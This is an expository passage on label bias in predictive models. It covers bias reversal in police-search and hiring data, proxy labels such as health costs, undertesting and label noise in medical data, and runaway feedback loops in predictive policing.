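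They split the searches into two parts. On one part, they trained a model to predict who had contraband, using all the information, including the stated reason. They used this model to estimate the risk of each person in the other part, set a separate risk threshold for each race, and treated everyone below the threshold as if the police had never searched them. Half the people always counted as searched, but the researchers varied the thresholds so that Black people made up between 80% and 95% of that half.

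Finally, they trained the three kinds of model on the altered records and counted the Black people in the riskier half of each model's predictions. As the simulated prejudice increased, this number fell for the model trained on search results, but rose for the model trained on the decision to search and for the one that counted everyone not searched as innocent.

The simulation shows that bias reversal can occur with real search results and the sort of features that police record. This was not certain beforehand, because there would be little reversal if age, time and place already conveyed most of what officers noticed. But Rambachan and Roth built the prejudice into the simulation. They made the simulated police rank people by estimated risk and then apply a lower threshold to one group, exactly as in their theory. The results therefore do not establish that real officers in New York behaved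 this way.

### When decision-makers misjudge people

Bias reversal can occur even when officers misjudge risk. Rambachan and Roth proved that random errors do not change the direction of the result if they are unrelated to anything about the person and follow certain distributions, including the bell curve. Overestimating the risk of everyone in the targeted group by the same amount does not change it either. An officer who overestimates their risk by 25 points will search the same people as an officer with τ = 0.25.

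The result can change if officers read one group's behaviour better than the other's. Suppose officers have no idea which members of one group carry drugs, so they search 100 at random and find drugs on about 14. In the group they read well, they search the 100 very suspicious people and find drugs on 50. A model trained on these searches will rate the misread group as safer, whether or not the officers dislike that group. In hiring, misreading a group makes it look worse. If a manager recognises talent in one group but chooses at random from another, the employees from the misread group will do worse on average, and a model trained on their performance will underrate that group's applicants.

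Feigenberg and Miller (2021), in *Would Eliminating Racial Disparities in Motor Vehicle Searches Have Efficiency Costs?*, tested how well Texas Highway Patrol troopers judge risk. They studied speeding stops, where chance largely determines which trooper stops a driver at a given place and time. Troopers searched drivers in about 1% of stops, but the tenth of troopers who searched most often did so in at least 3%. Troopers were about 160% more likely to search Black drivers than white drivers stopped at the same place and time.

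Troopers who searched twice as often found contraband twice as often, so their success rate per search was about the same. Feigenberg and Miller found a similar pattern when they compared the same troopers' searches in different places. The additional drivers searched by more active troopers were apparently about as likely to be carrying contraband as the others, contrary to the third step of the proof. The equivalent in the numerical example would be officers who can recognise ordinary-looking people but cannot tell slightly suspicious people from very suspicious ones. Whether they searched all 400 suspicious people or a random 100 of them, they would find drugs on about 27.5% of those they searched. A model would learn that rate for both groups, even if the officers set a much lower bar for searching one of them.

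*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) gives similar evidence from 88,666 job applications to a large American company. Recruiters rejected 95% of applicants without meeting them. The company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and the applicants whom strict recruiters chose for interview were no more likely to get a job than those whom lenient recruiters chose. Bias reversal in hiring requires stricter recruiters to choose better applicants, which did not happen here.

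Li and colleagues also trained a model on interviewed applicants to predict who would be hired. If the company had used it to choose whom to interview, Black and Hispanic applicants' share of interviews would have fallen from 9.4% to 4.2%. When the researchers gave extra credit to applicants whose prospects were uncertain, the share would have risen to 24.3%. Both methods selected applicants with a much higher estimated chance of being hired than those the recruiters chose. The study does not directly test Rambachan and Roth's theorem, because the researchers did not measure the recruiters' prejudice. The label was also a hiring decision by the same company, so it could reflect prejudice among interviewers.

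### When the recorded outcomes are prejudiced

The proof also assumes that officers record outcomes honestly, and Rambachan and Roth mention planted evidence as a case where this would fail. When τ = 0.25 in the example, the police search 400 people in the targeted group, and 110 of them have drugs. If officers planted drugs on 90 of the other 290, the records would show drugs on 200 of the 400. The model would learn a rate of 50%, the same as for the other group, and the reversal would disappear. If officers planted drugs on more than 90, the targeted group would look riskier. In the formula, planting drugs on 90 people adds a label part of 22.5 points to a selection part of 13.5.

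Prejudiced labels can cause a model to reject people more often than the prejudiced officials did. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) studies officials who record some qualified members of a group as unqualified. Suppose that 80% of the members above the proper cut-off are qualified, and officials record 40% of those as unqualified. Only 48% of the members above the cut-off are then recorded as qualified. If a model must answer yes or no and the recorded features don't distinguish these members further, it will make the fewest errors on the recorded labels by rejecting them all.

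Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, tested whether models inherit bias from their labels, using 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy. Admissions officers had scored each application from 4 to 20. The researchers treated these scores as correct, then raised men's scores and lowered women's by an average of b points, with b between 0 and 2.5. They trained models to predict the altered scores from numerical summaries of the application documents. Gender was not an input, but it could be predicted almost perfectly from the summaries (AUC 0.996).

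The researchers then changed names, pronouns and other signs of gender in the applications and measured how much the predicted scores changed. According to their formula, presenting an applicant as a man instead of a woman should change the score by −0.64 + 2b × 0.91 points. The −0.64 is a slight bias against men that the models had before the researchers altered the scores. The measured effects broadly matched the formula, which gives men a 3.9-point advantage when b = 2.5. Every applicant had a score, so the researchers introduced prejudice only through the labels, not through selection.

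### Fairness adjustments and biased inputs

Bias reversal is compatible with Kallus and Zhou's finding that a model adjusted for fairness on past stops still harms the groups the police treated more harshly. The two results differ because they rest on different assumptions. Kallus and Zhou assumed that officers acted only on recorded features, so a model's estimate for any given set of features would be right. The bias came from the adjustment, as it did when the bank equalised rates only among past borrowers.

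Removing race from the inputs can also change the result. Rambachan and Roth showed that bias reversal still occurs if the remaining features reveal each person's race exactly. Otherwise, the benefit may go to the wrong people. Suppose nearly all white people live in one district and nearly all Black people in another. Prejudiced police might start searching low-risk Black people who live in the mostly white district. The model would then learn a lower rate for that district, which would mostly benefit white people.

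Prejudice can affect the inputs as well. If police and prosecutors pursue Black people more readily for the same conduct, Black people will have more past convictions, and a model may treat convictions as a sign of risk. In *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) studied the effect of such differences on bail decisions in New York City. They used differences between judges, whom courts assign to cases almost at random, to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released.

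A conventional model trained on released defendants gave Black defendants risk scores 2.5 percentage points (8%) higher than those it gave white defendants who would have behaved the same way. Nearly all the inputs the researchers examined contributed to the gap. This finding is compatible with Rambachan and Roth's analysis, which holds the recorded features fixed and examines how predictions would change if the decision-makers were more prejudiced. The gap may not be a learned bias, because a model that predicts the correct rate for every set of inputs can still produce a gap if the groups' inputs differ. But the finding shows that a model trained only on people whom earlier decision-makers selected can still give a disadvantaged group higher risk scores.

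### Prejudice and the direction of the error

Even proof that past decisions were prejudiced would not show whether the model is too harsh or too lenient towards the group. The developers can tell the auditor which rows they used and whether the label was the result of a search or the decision to search. But the auditor would also need to know how well the officers judged people and whether they recorded outcomes honestly. Feigenberg and Miller could test troopers' judgement only because they knew which trooper made each stop and could argue that troopers were matched to stops largely by chance.

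An auditor also cannot infer the officers' prejudice from the results of their searches. Suppose the police searched 400 people in the targeted group and found drugs on 110, and searched 100 in the other group and found drugs on 50. The targeted group's lower success rate could result from a lower bar for searching that group, as when τ = 0.25, but it could also result from a 20% bar for everyone if the other group consisted of 100 people with a 50% risk and 900 with a 10% risk. An average success rate does not reveal the lowest risk at which the police were willing to search someone, which economists call the inframarginality problem. In this version of the town, 14% of each group still carry drugs, and a model trained on the searches would again learn 27.5% for the targeted group and 50% for the other, even though the police applied the same bar to both.

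## Labels that stand in for the outcome that matters

Developers often have no direct record of the outcome that matters, so they train their models on a proxy label, such as arrests in place of crimes. A police search, by contrast, directly shows whether a pedestrian is carrying drugs.

### Errors that are equal and errors that differ

Epidemiologists call an error in a recorded outcome nondifferential if it is equally common in the groups they are comparing, and differential if it is not. Suppose that everyone with an illness has the same chance, s, of getting a positive label, and everyone without it has the same chance, f. For people with inputs x,

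P(L = 1 | x) = f + (s − f) × P(Y = 1 | x)

As long as s is larger than f, people at higher risk get positive labels more often. A model trained on these labels will rank people correctly by risk, although its risk estimates will be wrong.

For example, if doctors detect 60% of cases everywhere and record no false ones, a patient with a 40% risk gets a prediction of 24%, and a patient with a 30% risk gets 18%. A hospital with one place to offer would correctly choose the first patient. But if doctors detect 90% of cases in the second patient's district, that patient's prediction rises to 27%, and the hospital gives them the place despite their lower risk.

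Label errors can do harm even when doctors miss the same share of cases in every group. If doctors detected 60% of cases everywhere, a hospital that treated everyone with a predicted risk above 25% would turn both patients away. Predicted risk would also fall short of true risk by more percentage points in groups with more illness.

### Why a held-out test agrees with the label

Held-out rows contain the same label errors as the training rows, so testing on them cannot reveal those errors. Guerdan and colleagues divide model building into two steps. In the measurement step, developers decide which recorded quantity will represent the outcome they care about. In the prediction step, they train a model to predict that quantity. Held-out data can check only the prediction step. Many developers take the measurement step without noticing, because using a column as the label implicitly assumes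 that it equals the true outcome. Guerdan and colleagues recommend a thought experiment called the Oracle Test, in which developers imagine a model that predicts the label perfectly and ask what would still worry them.

Errors in test labels can also make an unbiased model look biased. Suppose a model diagnoses everyone correctly, but 2% of younger patients' labels and 10% of older patients' labels are wrong at random. The model will score 98% accuracy on younger patients and 90% on older ones. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* (2023) warns about this effect and cites a study of standard chest X-ray collections that found the most label noise in the oldest patients.

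### The algorithm that predicted costs

Many American health systems run programmes that give extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments, to patients with complex illnesses. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to choose patients. By industry estimates, software of this kind scores about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product, using its scores for 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015.

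The software used the previous year's insurance claims, including each patient's age, sex, diagnoses, drugs and costs, but not race. Its label was the patient's total medical costs in the following year. The hospital automatically put forward everyone who scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

The software predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients cost $35,541 and white patients $34,059.

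The groups' health differed much more. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. At any given score, Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia.

The explanation is that care for Black patients cost about $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Black patients had fewer operations and specialist visits, but more emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point out that poorer patients may still lack transport or be unable to leave work or children. Doctors' attitudes and patients' distrust may also contribute. In one trial they cite, Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor took up more preventive care.

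The researchers estimated the effect on enrolment by replacing white patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients from below it, until the Black and white patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of patients above this cut-off who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. No hospital could choose patients this way, because the procedure relies on health measures from the year that the software is meant to predict.

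The researchers trained three new models in the same way but on different labels. Comparing these models gives a fairer guide to what a better label could achieve. The table describes the patients each model placed in the riskiest 3%.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
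| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The model trained on chronic conditions selected nearly twice as many Black patients as the one trained on total costs. A developer who compared overall accuracy might have missed that the choice of label mattered, because each model did best on its own label but reasonably well on the others.

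Doctors corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had drawn patients at random from those with the same scores, and 26.9% if it had chosen the patients with the worst predicted health at each score.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data on about 3.7 million patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Replacing the cost label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, while keeping the inputs and training method the same, reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

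### Whether this was a dataset audit

Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias by comparing patients' scores with their health. At the hospital, this meant bringing in new evidence as well as inspecting a dataset. They took costs from insurance claims and linked the scores to electronic health records to get diagnoses, blood tests and blood pressure. Blood pressure could not have been calculated from the claims.

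The manufacturer, by contrast, could probably have checked for this bias before selling the product, because the software's inputs had always included diagnoses. When it did check, by counting chronic conditions in its own data, it found the same bias. That check was a dataset audit by the definition used here.

Costs and diagnoses alone cannot show whether cost understated Black patients' need or the count of conditions exaggerated it. The count would exaggerate need if Black patients cost less because their conditions were milder, and cost would then be the better measure. Blood tests and blood pressure readings are evidence against that explanation. At equal scores, Black patients' systolic blood pressure was 5.7 points higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, was 0.6 percentage points higher.

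The count of conditions is imperfect because patients get a diagnosis only if they see a doctor. If Black patients have less access to care, their records probably omit more of their illnesses, so the true difference in health is larger than the recorded 4.8 against 3.8, which strengthens the conclusion.

*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tested AEquity, a metric meant to find such problems automatically, based on how readily a model learns from each group's data. Among patients with high predicted total costs, the metric differed between Black and white patients by 0.47. Among patients with many predicted chronic conditions, the difference was not statistically distinguishable from zero. A developer could have used this comparison to identify chronic conditions as the better label, but only because the dataset contained both labels. Among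 lower-risk patients, the metric differed significantly between the races for every label, so a difference alone does not show that a label is faulty.

Documentation could have prompted the comparison sooner. Under the consensus recommendations in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (2024), dataset makers should explain how they generated each label and highlight those at high risk of bias. One proxy the paper cites is the use of health-care costs to estimate need.

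### Five ways to miss the target

Cost was a poor label because it didn't measure the outcome that mattered. A label can also be misleading because an earlier decision changed the outcome or determined whether anyone observed it. Guerdan and colleagues distinguish five problems with proxy labels.

| Problem | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome measurement error | The label differs systematically from the outcome that matters | A manager's review stands in for job performance |
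| Intervention effects | A past decision changed the outcome | A pupil passes because the school provided a tutor |
| Selective labels | The outcome is visible after only one of the possible decisions | A court sees reoffending only by people it released |
| Selection bias | People's characteristics influenced the past decision | Groups that judges often detained are scarce in the data |
| Confounding | Something unrecorded influenced both the decision and the outcome | A doctor treats the patients who look most ill |

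When a decision has no effect on the outcome, outcome measurement error is the only one of these problems that can arise. For example, using a model to estimate the nutrients in a meal does not change the meal. Most consequential decisions do affect outcomes, so several of the problems often occur together.

Developers therefore have to specify which decision the true outcome assumes. A child welfare agency may want to know how likely a child is to be harmed if the agency does nothing, while a lender wants to know how likely an applicant is to repay if it grants the loan. Developers cannot read either probability directly from records of what happened after a mixture of past decisions. Guerdan and colleagues cite work showing that a model trained on such records underestimates the risk for people who respond best to help, who are often those an agency would most want to find.

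### Low risk because of treatment

Rich Caruana and colleagues described a well-known example in 2015. In the 1990s, researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit patients at high risk and treat the others at home. One model produced readable rules, including one that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. Asthma actually makes pneumonia more dangerous, so hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where they did better than the average pneumonia patient.

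Suppose 20% of pneumonia patients with asthma would die with ordinary care but only 5% die with intensive care, and hospitals give all of them intensive care. Other patients get ordinary care, and 10% of them die. A model will learn that patients with asthma have half the risk of other patients. Here Y is death with ordinary care and L is death with the care each patient received, so the label part of the bias is −15 points for patients with asthma and zero for the others. Every death is recorded correctly, and a held-out test would not reveal the bias, because 5% of the patients with asthma would die, as the model predicted.

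Adding a column for treatment would not solve the problem if every patient with asthma received intensive care, since there would be nobody to compare them with. If only some received it, an auditor could compare the two groups, but doctors probably chose the sicker patients for intensive care, which is the confounding in Guerdan and colleagues' table.

The researchers in the 1990s caught the error because they could read the rule and knew enough medicine to disbelieve it. A neural network trained on the same records predicted deaths more accurately, but nobody could read its rules. The team could have corrected how it handled asthma, but decided not to use it on patients because they feared it had learned similar errors that nobody had thought to look for. Caruana and colleagues later built models that display the effect of each input as a graph, so that doctors can check and edit them.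 This helps when an effect looks absurd, but a doctor might not notice if treatment made a condition look only slightly safer than it is.

Past decisions can also make a prediction look more accurate than it was. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (2021) considers tests that predict whether patients with brain injuries will recover. If doctors withdraw life support because a test predicts a poor outcome, the patient dies and the prediction appears correct, even if the patient might have recovered with continued treatment. Researchers who use these records to evaluate a new test will count it as wrong whenever it correctly predicts that such a patient could have recovered.

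### Untested patients recorded as healthy

Researchers who build medical models often label untested patients as healthy. Many definitions of sepsis, for instance, require laboratory results, so patients without them count as negative. One practical reason for doing this is that a model trained only on tested patients might be useful only for them, as with the ECG models trained on patients who had undergone catheterization. But untested patients who have the disease are then labeled incorrectly.

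*Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) defines two ways in which testing can be unequal. In disparate censorship, doctors test one group more often than another. In undertesting, they test people in one group less often than people at the same risk in another group. Earlier studies cited in the paper found that doctors screened Black patients less often for colon cancer and gave women fewer examinations for heart disease.

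A group can be undertested even if overall testing rates are equal. In this example, 40% of high-risk people and 10% of low-risk people are ill in both groups.

| | Group a | Group a tested | Group b | Group b tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 500 | 250 (50%) | 200 | 160 (80%) |
| Low risk | 500 | 70 (14%) | 800 | 160 (20%) |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 320 (32%) | 1,000 | 320 (32%) |

Doctors test 32% of each group overall, but at each level of risk they are less likely to test someone in group a. If they choose whom to test at random within each level, 20% of the high-risk people in group a get a positive label, compared with 32% in group b. A model that can tell the groups apart will learn those rates, although the true rate is 40% in both groups.

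An auditor can find differences in testing rates at the same level of risk if the dataset records who was tested. If it has only the final label, a negative result and a missing test look the same. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) recommends asking who got tested, who got referred and which settings used confirmatory tests before treating such a label as a diagnosis.

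Chang and colleagues also worked out when undertesting makes a model perform worse for one group than for another. They measured performance by AUC, both within groups and between them. If the groups have the same distribution of inputs and the same risk for any given inputs, no gap appears, however unequal the testing. The inputs then don't reveal group membership, so missed diagnoses lower the predictions for all groups alike. A gap can appear if one group is at higher risk on average and doctors undertest that group. Under some simplifying assumptions, including that a patient's inputs determine exactly whether they are ill, undertesting the lower-risk group causes no gap. Gaps can also appear when the same inputs imply different risks for different groups, as when women and men have different symptoms of a heart attack.

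If doctors skip tests only for healthy people, undertesting leads to no missed diagnoses and the negative labels are correct. But the dataset cannot show whether the untested patients were healthy, because they have no test results.

### When a model absorbs the error

Labels produced by software can also be wrong more often for some groups than for others. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021) found that models trained on large public X-ray collections missed illness more often in several groups, including women, Black patients and patients with Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. In the NIH collection, the models instead missed illness more often in men and people over 80. Software had extracted the labels in these collections from radiologists' reports, and the study warns that such labelling needs careful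 auditing. A gap between groups measured against these labels could come from the model's errors, the software's errors or both.

One way to separate them is to add a known error to the labels and test the model on labels without it. Ceccon and colleagues did this by flipping positive labels in seven datasets. Jones and Glocker report a similar experiment on medical images, covering eleven combinations of a dataset and a patient characteristic. In each, they chose one group, such as women, people aged 60 or over, or people with darker skin, and relabelled a random 25% of its positive cases as negative. They trained ten models on the altered labels and ten on the originals, then tested all twenty on the original labels.

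They also measured how well a separate model could tell the groups apart from the images alone.

| Images | Characteristic | AUC for guessing the group |
|---|---|---|
| Retina (PAPILA) | Sex | 0.64 |
| Skin (HAM10000) | Sex | 0.72 |
| Skin (HAM10000) | Age | 0.80 |
| Retina (PAPILA) | Age | 0.81 |
| Skin (Fitzpatrick17k) | Skin colour | 0.89 |
| Chest X-rays (CheXpert, MIMIC) | Age | 0.92, 0.93 |
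| Chest X-rays (CheXpert, MIMIC) | Race | 0.94, 0.95 |
| Chest X-rays (CheXpert, MIMIC) | Sex | 0.98, 0.99 |

The altered labels caused a statistically significant loss of accuracy only where the AUC for guessing the group was above 0.9. The loss generally grew as the groups became easier to tell apart, and it mostly affected the mislabelled group.

Jones and Glocker explain the pattern with the law of total probability. Writing G for a patient's group, the rate a model learns for an image x is an average over the groups:

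P(L = 1 | x) = Σ P(L = 1 | x, G) × P(G | x), summed over the groups

If the image reveals the group, one of the weights P(G | x) is close to 1, and the model learns that group's rate, including its label error. If the image gives no information about the group, the weights equal the groups' shares of the dataset, and everyone gets the same mixture.

Suppose an image implies a 60% chance of disease in either of two equally large groups. After the relabelling, 60% of such images are labelled positive in one group and 45% in the other. If a model can tell the groups apart, it learns these two rates and, with a 50% cut-off, classifies patients with such images in the mislabelled group as healthy. Otherwise it learns the average rate of 52.5% and still diagnoses both groups correctly.

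The shared figure is still 7.5 points too low for everyone, but the accuracy measure does not reflect this. A study can therefore find no significant loss of accuracy even though bad labels affected the model. With a larger share of bad labels or a higher cut-off, the error would start to cause missed diagnoses in both groups.

The comparison also has a weakness, because all six combinations above 0.9 are chest X-rays and all five below it are photographs of skin or retinas. Something else about chest X-rays, such as the size of the collections or the difficulty of the diagnoses, might explain part of the difference. Ceccon and colleagues' results make this less worrying. When they removed the inputs that best revealed the group from Adult and Folktables, flipped labels did less damage.

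### When more inputs make predictions worse

*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, by Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, shows that additional inputs can make a model worse when its label is a proxy for the outcome that matters. Developers commonly assume that more inputs can only help, since a model can ignore useless ones. In the paper's main example, a court wants to predict crime, but the records show only arrests. The police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily, so people who live there are more likely to be arrested for the same conduct.

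If two people have the same number of past arrests, the one from a more heavily patrolled neighbourhood probably committed fewer crimes, because fewer crimes lead to the same number of arrests there. That person is therefore less likely to offend again, if neighbourhood itself has little effect on crime. But they are more likely to be arrested again, so a model that uses neighbourhood to predict arrests will raise their score when it should lower it. Past arrests are a collider because both crime and policing cause them, and comparing people with equal arrest records creates a negative association between crime and policing.

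Zanger-Tishler and colleagues simulated this with a model in which every variable has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Policing and offending each raise arrests with a strength of 0.4, and past and future offending are correlated. The table gives the mean squared errors that their equations imply for three possible effects of neighbourhood on offending. Predicting the average for everybody would give an error of 1.

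| Effect of neighbourhood on offending | Error for arrests, without and with neighbourhood | Error for offending, without and with neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95, 0.84 | 0.98, 1.14 |
| 0.2 | 0.91, 0.76 | 0.94, 1.02 |
| 0.4 | 0.86, 0.68 | 0.85, 0.84 |

Adding neighbourhood to the model always improves its prediction of arrests, which is all a held-out test would measure. When neighbourhood has no effect on offending, adding it makes the model worse at predicting offending than no model at all. It begins to help predict offending only when it affects offending about as strongly as it affects arrests.

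Leaving out an input improves predictions of the true outcome if, among people who are alike in all the other inputs, it goes up with the proxy label but down with the true outcome, or the reverse. The proof assumes that the input has a linear effect on the model's predictions. An auditor can calculate the input's association with the proxy from the dataset, but usually not its association with the true outcome. If the label differs from the true outcome only by noise unrelated to the inputs, the usual advice to add more inputs holds.

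Zanger-Tishler and colleagues applied the idea to 25,918 people arrested for felonies in a large American county. They had records of later arrests but not of later crimes, so they simulated the crimes under different assumptions. Leaving out whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed area gave better predictions when they assumed that people arrested there were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age and number of past arrests. Including it gave better predictions when they assumed these people were sufficiently more likely to reoffend. They could not tell from the arrest records which assumption was right.

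Other evidence can sometimes show how a label differs from the outcome it stands in for. One study used the movement of mobile phones to estimate how often drivers speed, and found that police issued tickets at different rates in different neighbourhoods even after accounting for those estimates.

They had a better measure of the true outcome in a synthetic copy of Obermeyer and colleagues' data. They trained two models to predict cost, one on 150 inputs, including past costs and demographic details, and the other on only the 128 inputs that described current health. At every programme size they tried, the smaller model found more of the patients who had at least three chronic diseases the following year, and it enrolled more Black patients. Dropping inputs therefore achieved part of what a better label would have.

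### What several labels can show together

Developers often have more than one label they could use. Courts, for example, record new arrests, violent offences and missed hearings, and child welfare agencies record repeat referrals, foster placements and hospital visits. Guerdan and colleagues recommend training a model on one label and testing it on the others. If the model predicts several labels well, that is some evidence that each reflects the outcome that matters.

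In *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024) work out what such a comparison can show about fairness. Their criterion, sufficiency, requires that people with the same score have the same average outcome, whatever their group. Obermeyer and colleagues used much the same test when they compared the health of Black and white patients with equal scores.

Mhasawade and colleagues call a label unbiased if, among people with the same true outcome, it does not depend on group. This is the epidemiologists' nondifferential error. For labels that are consequences of the true outcome, the following holds:

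1. If a model satisfies sufficiency for the true outcome, it also satisfies it for any unbiased label.
2. A model that fails on an unbiased label must therefore fail on the true outcome.
3. A model that passes on an unbiased label may still fail on the true outcome, because a noisy label can hide the difference.

The inference is reversed for labels that cause the true outcome, such as high blood pressure when the outcome is a stroke. If such a label is unbiased, a model that passes the test on the label must also pass it on the outcome, but a model that fails on the label may still pass on the outcome.

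In a simulation with two unbiased labels and one biased label, researchers trained a model on the biased label. The model passed when they tested it on that label but failed on the true outcome and on both unbiased labels. The failure was easier to see on the less noisy unbiased label.

Mhasawade and colleagues then used the synthetic health data, treating costs as a biased label for health and chronic conditions as an unbiased one. When a model predicted costs without using race, white patients had higher costs and Black patients had more chronic conditions at the score where the hospital would ask doctors to consider a patient. A developer who looked only at costs might add race as an input to correct the model. When the researchers did this, the groups' costs became equal at that score, but the gap in chronic conditions grew because the model had learned more accurately how much less the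 health system spends on Black patients.

All of this depends on having at least one unbiased label and knowing which one it is. Mhasawade and colleagues say it is unclear whether anyone can identify a biased label without an unbiased one. If two labels disagree about which group is worse off, at least one is misleading, but the disagreement does not show which.

Agreement between labels can be just as uninformative if they share a fault. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 residents in each of two districts commit a crime. The police arrest 120 of them in the first district, which they patrol heavily, and 60 in the second. The courts convict 80% of those arrested, which gives 96 convictions in the first district and 48 in the second. A model trained on arrests will rate people in the first district as twice as risky, and a test on convictions will appear to confirm it. Adding prison sentences as a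 third label would not help, since they also begin with an arrest.

Statisticians can learn more from several labels when the labels go wrong for unrelated reasons. Latent class analysis, one of the methods Guerdan and colleagues review, treats the true outcome as hidden and estimates how often each label is wrong from the pattern of agreement between them. It assumes that, among people with the same true outcome, an error in one label does not make an error in another more likely. Arrests and convictions violate this assumption because an offender whom the police never catch is missing from both. Arrests and a confidential survey about people's own offences would come closer to meeting it, since the survey answers would not depend on where the police patrol, although people in some districts might be less willing to admit offences.

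## Feedback from a model's decisions into its later data

Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but old police records show 60% of it in the first district and 40% in the second. The police follow the records and send 60 patrols to the first district and 40 to the second. Each patrol finds 10 crimes a year in either district. The new records therefore show 600 crimes in the first district and 400 in the second, so the police keep the same split every year. A model trained on one year's records would perfectly predict the split in the next year's records, although actual crime is split 50/50.

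In most of the earlier examples, people had distorted the data before anyone trained a model. Here the model's predictions determine where the police patrol, and therefore what the next records contain. The crime records alone would not reveal this feedback loop, but a log of patrols would, because it would show ten crimes per patrol in both districts.

### Patrols as draws from an urn

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) analysed the problem in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* using a Pólya urn, a model from probability theory. Red and black balls in the urn stand for recorded crimes in two districts. Each day the police draw a ball at random, patrol the matching district and put the ball back. If they find a crime, they add another ball of the same colour.

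If the districts have equal crime, the share of red balls eventually settles at a random value, drawn from a beta distribution that depends only on the numbers of balls at the start. The crime rate affects only how quickly the urn fills. With 6 red and 4 black balls at the start, the long-run share averages 60%, but in 95% of runs it falls between about 30% and 86%. With 60 and 40, the range narrows to about 50% to 70%. With one ball of each colour, every share is equally likely.

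If the districts have unequal crime, all the patrols in the urn model eventually go to the district with more of it. Ensign and colleagues proved that this happens even if a patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in one district and an 11% chance in the other. The right split would give the second district 52% of patrols.

A yearly version shows how this happens. Suppose the first district again starts with 60% of patrols, but a patrol in the second now finds 11 crimes for every 10 in the first. If each year's patrols follow the previous year's records, the second district will have 52% of them after five years, which is almost exactly right. But feedback will then create an error in the other direction, giving the second district 63% of patrols after ten years and 88% after 25.

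### Crimes that the public reports

Police also record crimes that residents report, and these don't depend on where the patrols went. Let w be the weight of reported crimes in the records and 1 − w the weight of crimes that patrols find. Write λ₁ and λ₂ for the two districts' crime rates and x for the second district's share of patrols. If both kinds of record reflect the true rates, Ensign and colleagues' model settles where

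x = λ₂[(1 − w)x + w] / (λ₂[(1 − w)x + w] + λ₁[(1 − w)(1 − x) + w])

The right-hand side is the second district's share of new records, so at this point new records no longer change how patrols are divided between the districts. For rates of 10% and 11%, the equation gives the following results.

| Weight of reported crimes | Long-run share of patrols in the second district |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
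| 10% | 62% |
| 50% | 54% |
| 100% | 52% |

Even a small weight on accurate reports prevents the extreme result. If the districts have equal crime, any weight on these reports will eventually bring the split to 50/50. Otherwise, the split is exactly right only when crimes found by patrols have no weight. Reports help less if residents of one district are more reluctant to call the police, and Ensign and colleagues acknowledge considerable evidence that reporting varies by area and type of crime.

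They also propose a correction for crimes that patrols find. If a district gets 60% of patrols, the police should discard 60% of the crimes they find there before updating the model. In the opening example, they would keep 240 of the 600 finds in the first district and 240 of the 400 in the second, and the next split would be 50/50. The correction works because the chance of patrolling a district and then keeping a find is the same in both districts, 0.6 × 0.4 in the first and 0.4 × 0.6 in the second. It is closely related to weighting borrowers by the inverse of their chance of getting a loan, and it has the same limitation, since a district without patrols has no finds to keep. It also requires knowing the chance of patrolling each district, which a list of crimes does not contain.

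### Oakland and Los Angeles

PredPol, a program that police in Los Angeles and other American cities have used, predicts crime from past incidents alone and assumes that each crime raises the chance of others nearby. In 2016 Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated its use against drug crime in Oakland, California. They gave the program police drug records and estimated actual drug use from public health surveys. The program repeatedly sent officers back to the same neighbourhoods, and its predictions moved away from the estimated pattern of drug use. This policing would have targeted Black people about twice as often as white people, although the surveys suggested that the two groups used drugs at similar rates.

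Ensign and colleagues used the same data to test their urn model. One region of Oakland had 609 recorded incidents and another had 7, but according to survey-based estimates, the second had nearly two-thirds as much daily drug use as the first. The first should therefore have received 61% of patrols. When the simulated police learned only from incidents they found themselves, the first region came to receive all the patrols. With the correction, its share settled near 61%. Over 300 simulated years, the allocations from PredPol's own algorithm varied widely from run to run, but with the correction they fluctuated around the right share.

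The results of these simulations depend on their assumptions. Patrols mostly discover drug offences themselves, but victims report most burglaries and car thefts. In a Los Angeles field trial concerning those property crimes, officers received maps from the algorithm on randomly chosen days and from human analysts on the other days. P. Jeffrey Brantingham, who had helped develop PredPol, and colleagues reported in 2018 that the racial make-up of arrests did not differ significantly between the two sets of days.

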